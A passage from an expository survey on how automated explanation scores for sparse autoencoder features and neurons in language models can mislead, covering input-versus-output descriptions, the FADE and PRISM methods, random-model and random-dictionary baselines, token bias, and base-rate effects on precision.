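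They propose two ways to describe a feature by its effects. The first, VocabProj, takes the direction v that the feature adds to the activation vector and computes

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns an activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest entries in w and suppresses those with the lowest. An explainer describes the feature from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random prompts with and without the feature set to a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. Neither method requires searching a corpus for passages that activate the feature.

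Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with the usual ones, which come from strongly activating passages, on more than 12,000 features and neurons in four models. In the input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five have higher average activation. In the output test, the subject model continues prompts such as "I think" while the researchers amplify either the feature or one of two random features. A judge model then picks which of the three sets of texts fits the description. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

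The usual descriptions won the input test and generally lost the output test, often by as much as 15 to 30 points. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall. For Gemma 2, they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is fairly noisy, but the same pattern appeared across models and feature types. They also report that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on intervention.

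An input-based score will misjudge some features. If a feature fires on many unrelated passages but always promotes the same few words, its score will be low even though its effect is easy to describe. A "dead" feature, which never fires on the sample, can't get a score. In some Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of the features were dead by this definition. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new prompts from output descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token, so they show that the features can fire but not that they mean much.

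How often a feature's input and output descriptions differ depends on how strictly researchers compare them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both descriptions for 100 SAE features and judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. In another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

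Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, studied 215 Gemma 2 features for which an automated agent had found well-supported descriptions of both what activates the feature and what it promotes. The two descriptions differed for 70.7% of the features, but mostly by naming related concepts. For example, one feature fires on mentions of tourism and promotes names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, so describing it as "tourism" is incomplete but hardly misleading. Only 7% of the features had no established connection between the two. One of these fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

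The difference between what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output matters most for steering, which means changing a model's output by raising a feature's activation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features with clear effects on the output steered the model well, while features selected for their inputs steered it poorly even when they seemed relevant. The study's input measure compares the passages that activate a feature with the tokens it promotes. This isn't an explanation score, so the result supports the distinction but doesn't directly test the scores.

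### Bad features and bad descriptions

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents four measures that help separate incoherent features from coherent ones with bad descriptions. A language model rates how strongly each natural passage expresses the described concept, and the researchers discard those that only partly express it.

| Measure | What it compares | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
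| Clarity | Activations on new texts written from the description, against random natural text | The description is too imprecise, or wrong |
| Responsiveness | Activations on natural passages with the concept, against those without it | The concept doesn't raise the feature's activation |
| Purity | How many of the strongly activating passages contain the concept | The feature also responds to other things |
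| Faithfulness | How often the concept appears in the model's output as the feature's activation changes | The feature doesn't promote the concept |

Clarity and responsiveness both use |2A − 1|, where A is the AUROC, here the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it. Chance gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1. Purity is the average precision, which adds up precision p over all possible activation thresholds, weighted by the gain in recall r at each one:

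purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

For faithfulness, R₀ is the share of outputs that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R is the highest share that any setting of the feature achieves:

faithfulness = max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

If the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature off and 25% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17.

One feature in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because natural passages that activate the feature do contain the word. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will write about clothing, which does not activate the feature. The feature is good, but its description is too broad. Another feature's description correctly names its main concept, but purity is low because the feature itself is mixed and responds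 to other things as well. A single score would be lower in both cases, without showing whether the description or the feature needs fixing.

The averages in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b show the same distinction. SAE features had higher purity than neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Puri and colleagues traced the lower clarity partly to a group of features with fairly good responsiveness and purity, whose descriptions were close to the right concept but not precise enough to produce activating text. Changing only the explainer, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, raised average clarity from 0.39 to 0.61 and purity from 0.35 to 0.73 for the same SAE features. A low score can therefore be due largely to a weak explainer.

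Puri and colleagues took published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected the 10% with the best simulation scores. These were only marginally better than the full sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. They attribute this to the explainer, which its developers had trained on descriptions that simulated well. The problem may therefore be less severe for explainers without that training.

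Faithfulness was low throughout, at about 0.17 for SAE features and 0.01 for neurons. These scores don't show that the features have no effect, because the measure misses features that suppress a concept and tests only for the concept in the description, which is usually based on inputs that activate the feature. In a separate comparison, faithfulness rose from 0.21 to 0.29 when descriptions were based on the tokens the feature promotes, while clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

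### Features that need several descriptions

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces PRISM, a method that gives each feature five descriptions in case it has more than one meaning. PRISM collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the feature's activation range, sorts them into five groups by similarity, and has a language model describe each group. If the descriptions are very different, the feature probably has several meanings. OpenAI had labelled one GPT-2 XL neuron "possibly monosemantic" (having a single meaning), but PRISM found separate groups for quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

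PRISM scores a description by having a language model write texts that fit it, then using AUROC to measure whether those texts activate the feature more than control texts do. One of the study's two sanity checks gives each feature descriptions that belong to other features. The other replaces the strongly activating texts with random sentences and describes random groups of them.

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of five | Average of five |
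|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| From groups of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other features | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The averages fall almost to chance in both checks, so the original descriptions contain information about their features. The best-of-five column is harder to interpret because, even with descriptions of the wrong features, the best of five random attempts reaches 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 that OpenAI's single, genuine explanations get on this test. A method that tries five descriptions and keeps the best should be compared with 0.65, not 0.5. PRISM's 0.85 is still well above that, which supports the idea that many neurons need more than one description.

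The results for SAE features were much weaker. On Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 2, PRISM's best descriptions averaged 0.54 and its average descriptions 0.43. Yet the five descriptions of each feature were more alike than for any other model in the study, so by PRISM's measure these features came closest to having a single meaning. The scores may be low because PRISM selects texts by their average activation over up to 512 tokens, which may work poorly for features that fire on only one or two tokens. Whatever the reason, a feature's descriptions can agree with each other and still predict its activations poorly.

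Adding more descriptions doesn't help with features that are hard to describe in language. The PRISM study gives graph-like syntactic structures and algorithmic operations as examples, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues give features that track position. Both methods would give such features low scores, even if they were important to the model.

### How defenders of the score can reply

Defenders of input-based scores can reply that these scores were never meant to show what a feature does. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the aim of automated scoring as measuring whether a feature responds to one coherent concept, which is close to the first of Bricken and colleagues' three conditions. On this view, a score isn't faulty because it doesn't measure causal effects, and researchers who want to know about those can add a causal test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports both an input score and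 a steering-based output score for each explanation.

This reply is a sound response to the intervention results, provided that researchers don't use a high score as evidence that a feature will be useful for steering or editing a model. It doesn't apply to the observational test, because the score is meant to measure how well explanations describe inputs, and precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 are failures to do that. It also doesn't help with coherent features that the explainer describes badly.

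Many of these results support treating the score as useful but insufficient. When a feature scores low, researchers have reason to try a better explainer, a narrower description, several descriptions or one based on outputs before deciding that the feature is meaningless. They also have reason to test a high score further. They can check whether new texts written from the explanation activate the feature, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) calls complementary to the usual scoring, whether a random description does nearly as well, and whether changing the feature's activation has the expected effect. Chen adds that a scorer must beat every rule that answers the same items without reading the explanation.

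Description quality may vary systematically between dictionaries, which would make it difficult to compare them by explanation score. Puri and colleagues found that clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when a Gemma 2 SAE grew from 16,000 to 65,000 features, while purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. They suggest that the larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes exact descriptions harder to write. In SAEBench, by contrast, scores generally rose with dictionary size. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different tests and different sets of SAEs, but a researcher choosing a dictionary size could reach opposite conclusions depending on the test.

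## Whether the scores favour features tied to single tokens

Dictionaries also differ in how many of their features respond to a single token. These features are the easiest to explain, because every passage given to the explainer has the same token marked. They are also the easiest to predict, because the scorer only has to look for that token. A dictionary with many of them can therefore have a high average score even if its other features are poor. A feature for the word "papers" is interpretable, but finding it reveals little about what the model has learned, since the word was already in the input.

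Suppose that a feature fires on every "the", and that the explanation is "the word 'the'". The explanation is correct, and a competent scorer will do well on any test. Now suppose that the feature fires on "the" only in legal documents, but the explainer writes the same explanation. In fuzzing, the scorer accepts all the positive items, because the brackets are around "the". In a negative item with one random token in brackets, it goes wrong only if that token happens to be "the". If one token in twenty is "the", the balanced accuracy is

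½ (1 + 0.95) = 0.975

In detection, the scorer accepts every passage that contains "the" anywhere. Treating tokens as independent, a 32-token passage has no "the" with probability 0.95³², or about 0.19, so the balanced accuracy is

½ (1 + 0.19) ≈ 0.60

Paulo and colleagues describe how explanations that name the right tokens but leave out the context can still score well on fuzzing and comparatively badly on detection, especially when the tokens are common. For example, their explanation about linking verbs scored far better on fuzzing than on detection. They suggest using both scores to check whether the scorer is right for the right reason.

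The check works much less well for rare words. If the token makes up one in 10,000 instead of one in twenty, the same incomplete explanation gets about 0.998 on detection, because hardly any negative passage contains the word. A large gap between the scores is good evidence that the explanation lacks context, but a small gap is weak evidence that it doesn't. The gap also can't pick out features that respond to a token everywhere, since those score high on both tests. (Scorers may exploit the brackets themselves too, which is a separate fault in the test items.)

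### The token-lookup baseline

Bills and colleagues compared their explanations with a method that ignores context. Atkinson and Feucht describe it as a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation on each token. The method predicts the neuron's activity in a new passage by looking up each token. In a further baseline, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the table's top entries. Researchers can compare this explanation with the table to gauge how much is lost in putting a list of tokens into words. Comparing an ordinary explanation with the table helps show whether it adds anything about context.

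In the earlier "don't stop" example, the explanation "the word stop" scored 0.67 because it also predicted a firing at "bus stop". Suppose the neuron's average activation on "stop" over a large corpus is 0.3. The table then predicts 0.3 on both occurrences and zero elsewhere. Since the correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, the table also scores 0.67. An explanation that mentions "don't" and "won't" scores 1.0, and the extra 0.33 is the part that depends on context. A researcher who saw only the 0.67 couldn't tell that a table of single words would have scored the same.

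Scores in this comparison fell with depth. The baseline helped find interesting neurons as well as judge explanations. Dan Mossing, one of the study's researchers, found many non-trivial neurons, including some that respond to similes, by comparing them with token baselines. A neuron whose activity the table predicts badly is a good candidate for responding to context, although it may just be noisy.

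The table is hard to outscore on neurons that fire on many different words, because it has a separate number for every token in the vocabulary, far more than a one-sentence explanation can express. An explanation can therefore score lower than the table and still describe the neuron well. A lower score matters most when the explanation is that the neuron responds to something more abstract than its tokens.

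### Features from subject models with random parameters

A more drastic test of how much of the score comes from tokens is to score features from a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomised versions and a control. The versions differ partly in their embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before the first layer.

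| Version | What is random | Does a token always have the same input vector? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Yes |
| Step 0 | All parameters, as they were before training began | Yes |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All parameters, drawn afresh with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Yes |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices | Yes |
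| Control | The input vectors, drawn afresh at every occurrence of a token; the parameters are the trained ones | No |

They trained separate TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each version, using 100 million tokens of RedPajama. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries, with 32 features active per token. Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 random features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing, with AUROC as the measure.

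For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing curves for the trained model and the randomised versions overlapped across the layers, and the control scored near chance. Results were broadly similar for the other model sizes and for detection. The agreement between fuzzing and detection is to be expected if many of the features respond to a single token wherever it occurs.

In the control, a word's vector is different at every occurrence, so the features have no stable relation to the text and their explanations score poorly. The overlap between the trained and randomised models therefore can't be due to a scorer that rates every explanation highly.

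Heap and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment to rule out simpler causes. Training on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results for the 70M and 410M models, and changing the number of features or the sparsity on Pythia-160M made little difference. On Pythia-1B they also tried a very small SAE, with only twice as many features as the activation vector has entries and four active features per token. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its explanation scores stayed close to those of the standard SAEs. An SAE trained on only a million tokens scored slightly lower in the first layers and much lower in the later ones. Explanation scores can therefore reveal some kinds of bad SAE, but apparently not all.

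Scores for the randomised models were relatively low on Pythia-70M, but the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. Heap and colleagues speculate that they rose because the SAEs grow along with the models, so each feature can cover something more specific. If so, part of the improvement that researchers see in larger dictionaries would also occur with a randomised subject model.

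Bricken and colleagues ran a similar test at Anthropic in 2023, on a model with a single layer, and found that explanation scores separated the trained model from the random one. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, quotes their description of the random model's features. Many of these features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would. A test on a one-layer model can't show whether explanation scores also separate trained from random models when the models are larger, and the results on Pythia suggest that they often don't.

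### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues had expected the randomised models to yield simpler features, so they also measured how concentrated each feature is on particular tokens. Take the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and let pₜ be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero. A feature whose activation is spread equally over four tokens has an entropy of log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and one spread equally over 64 tokens has an entropy of 6 bits.

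Unlike the explanation score, entropy distinguishes the trained model from the randomised ones. In the trained model it rises from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent things that many different words can express. In the randomised models it tends to be lower and doesn't rise with depth in the same way. Entropy alone doesn't measure meaning, however, because a feature that fires on unrelated tokens also has high entropy, and the control has high entropy throughout.

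In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, individual features with higher entropy tend to have lower scores, so a feature is explainable mostly to the extent that it responds to few tokens. In the control, entropy is high, scores are low and the two are unrelated. The downward trend is weaker in the trained model than in the randomised ones, because the trained model also has features with both high entropy and high scores. These fire on many different tokens, and the explanation correctly describes what the tokens have in common. Researchers most want to find these features, but the average score obscures them.

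Suppose that 90% of one dictionary's features respond to single tokens and score 0.95, while the rest score 0.55. In another dictionary, 40% respond to single tokens and score 0.95, while 60% respond to broader concepts and score 0.88. Both dictionaries average about 0.91, although most of the second consists of good features that the first lacks.

The samples that Heap and colleagues published support this reading. Among the features from randomised models, one in layer 12 has "small" as the active token in its three strongest passages, one in layer 24 has "tasks", and one in layer 20 has "Stark", from a place name, a company and the character Tony Stark. The explainer described the "Stark" feature as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", which is completely wrong and far more abstract than what the passages show. Explainers can make token features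 sound like concepts, so a reader who sees only the explanations could easily believe that the random model had learned about authority.

In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that single-token features account for the whole result, because "activates on this token" is the easiest hypothesis for a language model to predict. The participant also pointed out that SAEs on trained models contain features that a random transformer wouldn't have, such as one that tracks position. Another reply blamed the evaluation method instead of SAEs. Heap and colleagues take a similar view. They don't claim that SAEs capture no more from a trained model than from a random one, and they recommend routine random baselines and measures of how abstract a feature is.

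Entropy is an imperfect measure of abstractness, and Heap and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a direct one. The "don't stop" neuron has zero entropy because it fires on only one token, but it also depends on the preceding word, and a random model would be unlikely to have it. A lookup table would reveal this dependence by wrongly predicting that the neuron fires at "bus stop". Conversely, a feature that fires on "small", "smaller" and "smallest" has higher entropy than one that fires on "small" alone, but is hardly more abstract.

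### Whether sparse text explains the result

One defence of the score is that SAE features from random models deserve their high scores. Language is itself sparse, since any one word appears in only a small share of passages, and rare words correspond to concepts. If a random network passes this structure along, an SAE can recover it.

Heap and colleagues show why this is plausible with a simple calculation. Let z be a long list of rare causes, such as which word is present, and let the input vector be a mixture of them plus a little noise:

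x = Dz + ε

A random layer that multiplies by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The same rare causes remain, and only their directions change, from the columns of D to those of WD. An SAE learns the directions anyway. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, so the calculation doesn't show what happens in a transformer.

Heap and colleagues therefore ran toy experiments with a random two-layer network. The inputs combined 512 artificial features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and SAEs represented them far more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. After both had passed through the network, the difference was much smaller, and even the noise had become fairly easy to represent sparsely. A random network can apparently create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector,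 also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether creating or preserving sparse structure matters more in transformers.

However, sparsity that a network creates from noise wouldn't produce a high explanation score, because the scorer has to predict activity from the text. The control's near-chance result fits this, but it isn't a clean test because the control uses the trained parameters. The high scores most likely arise because each word keeps a consistent vector, which a random network transforms but doesn't destroy.

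Earlier work on chess, which Heap and colleagues cite, also gives indirect support. It found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained transformers than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork (one knight attacking two pieces) need not be rare, so features that merely reflect the sparse elements of the input wouldn't match the useful concepts, which makes trained and random models easier to tell apart.

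The defence is probably right about where the random models' features come from, and those features are predictable, as their scores indicate. But researchers use SAEs to learn about the subject model, and a feature that any random network would also yield is no evidence of what training did. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay written at Apollo Research, draws this distinction between features of the activations, which help describe their statistical structure, and features of the model, which the model's computations use.

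The essay's example, which involves no random parameters, has activations that lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 features might assign each feature to a tiny segment of the curve, so that only a few are active at a time, while the model represents the curve with a different set of directions. Each feature might be easy to explain if its segment corresponded to a recognisable kind of text. A high explanation score would then be accurate about the data but misleading about how the model represents it.

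### Random dictionaries on a trained subject model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the subject model. They tested whether an SAE has to learn good features to score well on activations from a trained model, which was Gemma-2-2B in their main experiments.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder partly or wholly fixed at random values:

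- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction throughout training, and the SAE can learn only when to use it.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, the direction that activates each feature is random, and the SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

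GPT-4o mini described 200 random features per SAE, using up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated each one. For each feature, it then classified 50 passages that activate it at varying strengths and 50 that don't. The explanation score was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The qualitative examples include features for future events and deadlines, for measurements, and for words expressing kindness. These are broader than single words, so token-level bias is a less natural explanation for these scores than for those of the random subject models.

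The 0.87 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is the least random of the baselines. Its encoder is free to learn, and the explanation score depends only on when a feature fires. With a frozen encoder, where the activation pattern is random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The score was therefore sensitive to random activation patterns but not to the constraint on the decoder.

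The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they might seem. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, and Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting vectors is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out close alignment by luck, but the SAE can still use the freedom it has left. If r is a feature's random starting direction, the constraint permits

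v = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. In a space this large, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to r, so a feature can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with whatever direction is useful. This is well short of a match, but a random vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

Tightening the constraint should reduce this freedom. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.31. Scores there fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 on a test of whether a single feature can identify a concept, and from 0.73 to 0.68 on a test of targeted edits, though reconstruction worsened more. Korznikov and colleagues ran this comparison only for these three measures, so it doesn't show how the explanation score would change. The explanation scores also come from one training run, while the other measures come from three, and a difference of 0.03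 is too small to interpret confidently in either direction.

A score based on a feature's effects may be better at detecting random dictionaries. On Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues changed the activity of individual features and measured how well an explanation fitted the text the model then produced. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a randomly initialised one, especially when the changes were strong. The randomly initialised SAE had no training, so it was an easier baseline to beat than a soft-frozen decoder.

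Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

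This is strong evidence against judging a dictionary by reconstruction. It doesn't bear directly on explanation scores, because the artificial vectors don't come from text, so an explainer has nothing to read. The artificial features are also independent, unlike those in a real model. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other designs almost none, but on Gemma the frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

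### Comparing dictionaries after these results

The two kinds of random baseline support different conclusions. If features from a random subject model score as high as those from a trained one, the average score can't show that training produced the trained model's features. If a constrained dictionary scores as high as an unconstrained one on the same trained model, the score can't show that the unconstrained directions are better. Neither result means that a trained SAE's features are meaningless, and the features in Pythia-6.9B with both high entropy and high scores are evidence that some represent much more than single words.

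Token features may have affected the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, in which SAEs clearly beat ICA only in the early layers. In the trained models that Heap and colleagues studied, features in the early layers were also the most concentrated on particular tokens. The SAEs' lead may therefore come partly from isolating individual words better than ICA does. That would help anyone who wants to know which words a layer represents, but it is a weaker reason to think that sparsity helps find concepts. Comparing only features of similar entropy, and subtracting a token-lookup table's score from each feature's score, would show how much of the lead remains.

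## Whether the scores look only at strong activations and easy negatives

Subtracting a token-lookup table's score shows what context adds only if the test includes passages where context matters. For the neuron that fires on "don't stop", one such passage would be about a bus stop. These passages are scarce because researchers mostly show the explainer the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, and mostly test the scorer against random passages, which rarely have anything to do with the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) calls the ten strongest passages the standard selection for the explainer and uses ten random sentences per feature as negatives.

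### Effects on recall and precision

Showing the explainer only strong activations mainly risks lowering recall. If a feature responds strongly to one thing and weakly to several others, the explanation will cover only the first. The score won't reflect this omission if the test passages are also strong activations. Paulo and colleagues could detect it because they drew test passages from every tenth of the activation range. Explanations written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive passages but recognised fewer active ones, and they got worse faster as the activations weakened.

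Using examples from the whole range instead of only the strongest had little effect on the average score. The median rose from 0.73 to 0.77 for fuzzing and from 0.72 to 0.74 for detection. Scores varied far more between features, with the middle half of the fuzzing scores running from 0.64 to 0.83 when the strongest examples were used. On embedding scoring, which ranks passages by how similar their numerical representations are to the explanation's, the strongest examples did slightly better (0.70 against 0.68).

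Random negatives hide low precision, because they rarely include text that a broad explanation wrongly covers. Gao and colleagues note that measuring precision is extremely expensive when GPT-4 has to simulate every token. They turned to explanations made of token patterns, which a program can check and which are built from the shortest stretch of text that still activates the feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar, informal check in which language models turned explanations into regular expressions (patterns for searching text). About half of the features tested had an F1 of at least 0.995, and the explanations of the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Regular expressions suit features tied to particular words, so the proportion could be quite different for features that respond to a topic.

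Strong examples can also make an explanation too broad, because the explainer isn't shown text where the feature is inactive. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles, which an existing explanation described as third-person singular verbs. That explanation fits every example, but new text written from it failed to activate the feature. Neuronpedia's explanation described another feature as web development instructions, and text written from it also failed to activate the feature. Text written from a narrower explanation, which named the programming language Dart, activated that feature strongly.

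### Different meanings in different corpora

Before researchers used language models to write explanations, they already knew that strongly activating examples could mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier Google language model, using about 625,000 sentences from four corpora. Neuron 221 in its last layer seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each corpus they describe. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the strongest sentences began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

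Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences with the strongest activations or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets, but they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's vector space. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has one meaning, or even that it is a special direction.

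The cause is partly geometric. Each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space, where similar sentences lie close together. Any direction has a furthest point in each region, and the sentences near that point will resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Still, Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions with a more general meaning. They divided each neuron's activation range into fifths and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23–30% of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of the pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora, but that is still well above what chance would give for four corpora at once.

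Explanation scores have this problem too when the explainer's examples and the test passages come from the same corpus. New passages from that corpus don't help, because an explanation of neuron 221 as "questions about songs" might well predict its strongest activations on other Quora questions. The figure of 2.5 patterns shouldn't be applied to SAE features, since Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons that respond to whole sentences in a model without SAEs. But gaps in a corpus affect SAE features too. Liu and colleagues tried many tokens in short artificial prompts and found that one Gemma 2 feature responded most strongly to "endforeach", a PHP keyword that was missing from the feature's examples on Neuronpedia.

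### Rare features and the base rate

The firing rate of a feature determines how much a few wrong acceptances matter. Suppose that a scorer, using some explanation, accepts 90% of the passages on which the feature fires and 5% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is

½ (0.90 + 0.95) = 0.925

In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, about 95% of the passages it accepts are right. In ordinary text, the precision depends on the firing rate π:

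precision = 0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))

If the feature fires on one passage in 1,000, then 100 of every 100,000 passages are active, and the scorer accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 4,995 of the 99,900 inactive passages, so only about 1.8% of the passages it accepts (90 of 5,085) are active.

This firing rate isn't unusually low, since most features that Paulo and colleagues studied fire on less than 0.1% of the data. For half of its acceptances to be right, the scorer could accept only about 0.09% of inactive passages, a rate too small for tests of the usual size to measure. A scorer that accepts 1% of inactive passages has a 37% chance of rejecting all 100 negatives in a random sample, which would look like perfect precision. If it still accepts 90% of active passages, its precision in ordinary text would be only about 8%.

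Even with a precision of 1.8%, the explanation is still informative, because the passages the scorer accepts are about 18 times as likely to activate the feature as passages picked at random. The 5% false positive rate may also come from scorer errors rather than a broad explanation. But if someone used this explanation to search a large corpus for passages that activate the feature, almost all the results would be wrong, despite the score of 0.925.

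### Which measures notice a wrong explanation

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether common measures detect explanations that are too narrow or too broad. They labelled each input according to whether it contained the concept that a neuron responds to. In the missing-labels test, they deleted a random half of the positive labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both tests. A measure passed a test if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons.

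The table gives some of their results for real neurons, averaged over several vision and language models.

| Measure | Fell when labels were missing (%) | Fell when there were extra labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 |
| AUROC | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4 | 99.9 |
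| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |

Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation with uniform sampling, F1, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs where the concept is present and the feature fires, divided by the number where either is true). Balanced accuracy and AUROC, which researchers commonly use for detection and fuzzing, often missed explanations that were too broad.

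Rarity explains most of these failures. If a concept is present in one input in 1,000, doubling the number of positive labels mislabels only about 0.1% of the remaining inputs. Balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, although half of the positive labels are now wrong and F1 falls to 0.67. Deleting half of the original positive labels instead also lowers F1 to 0.67, but balanced accuracy falls to 0.75. Balanced accuracy therefore penalises a narrow explanation much more than a broad one with the same F1. For neurons that fired on more than 10% of the inputs, every measure except recall detected the extra labels.

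Sampling can also make a good measure fail. Correlation passed both tests on uniformly sampled inputs but failed with top-and-random sampling. Switching from balanced accuracy to F1 wouldn't help much if the test still used 50 active passages and 50 random negatives. If one input in 1,000 had an extra label, only about one such test in 20 would include a wrongly labelled passage.

Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose function they knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, to test how reliably each measure ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88 out of a possible 1 with uniform sampling but only 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80, almost the same as F1's 0.81, so its failure to detect overly broad explanations matters less when the alternatives are very different concepts. These experiments used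 existing labels where possible, so they leave out most of the mistakes a language model would make when scoring. The extra labels were also random, whereas a real explanation is usually too broad in a meaningful way, but replacing them with real broader categories gave almost the same results.

### Feature sensitivity

Writing new text that should activate a feature and checking whether it does is a direct way to look for missed errors. Tian, Tian and Hu define a feature's sensitivity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* as the probability that it activates on text similar to its activating examples. If the explanation described those examples perfectly, the feature's sensitivity would be close to the explanation's precision.

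Their method uses no explanations, so a bad explanation can't be mistaken for an unreliable feature. GPT-4.1-mini received 15 short passages that activate a feature, ten of them among those that activate it most strongly, with the active tokens marked. It then wrote ten new passages with the same properties, and the feature's sensitivity was the share of these that activated it. In early experiments, adding automated explanations to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the explanations were sometimes too general.

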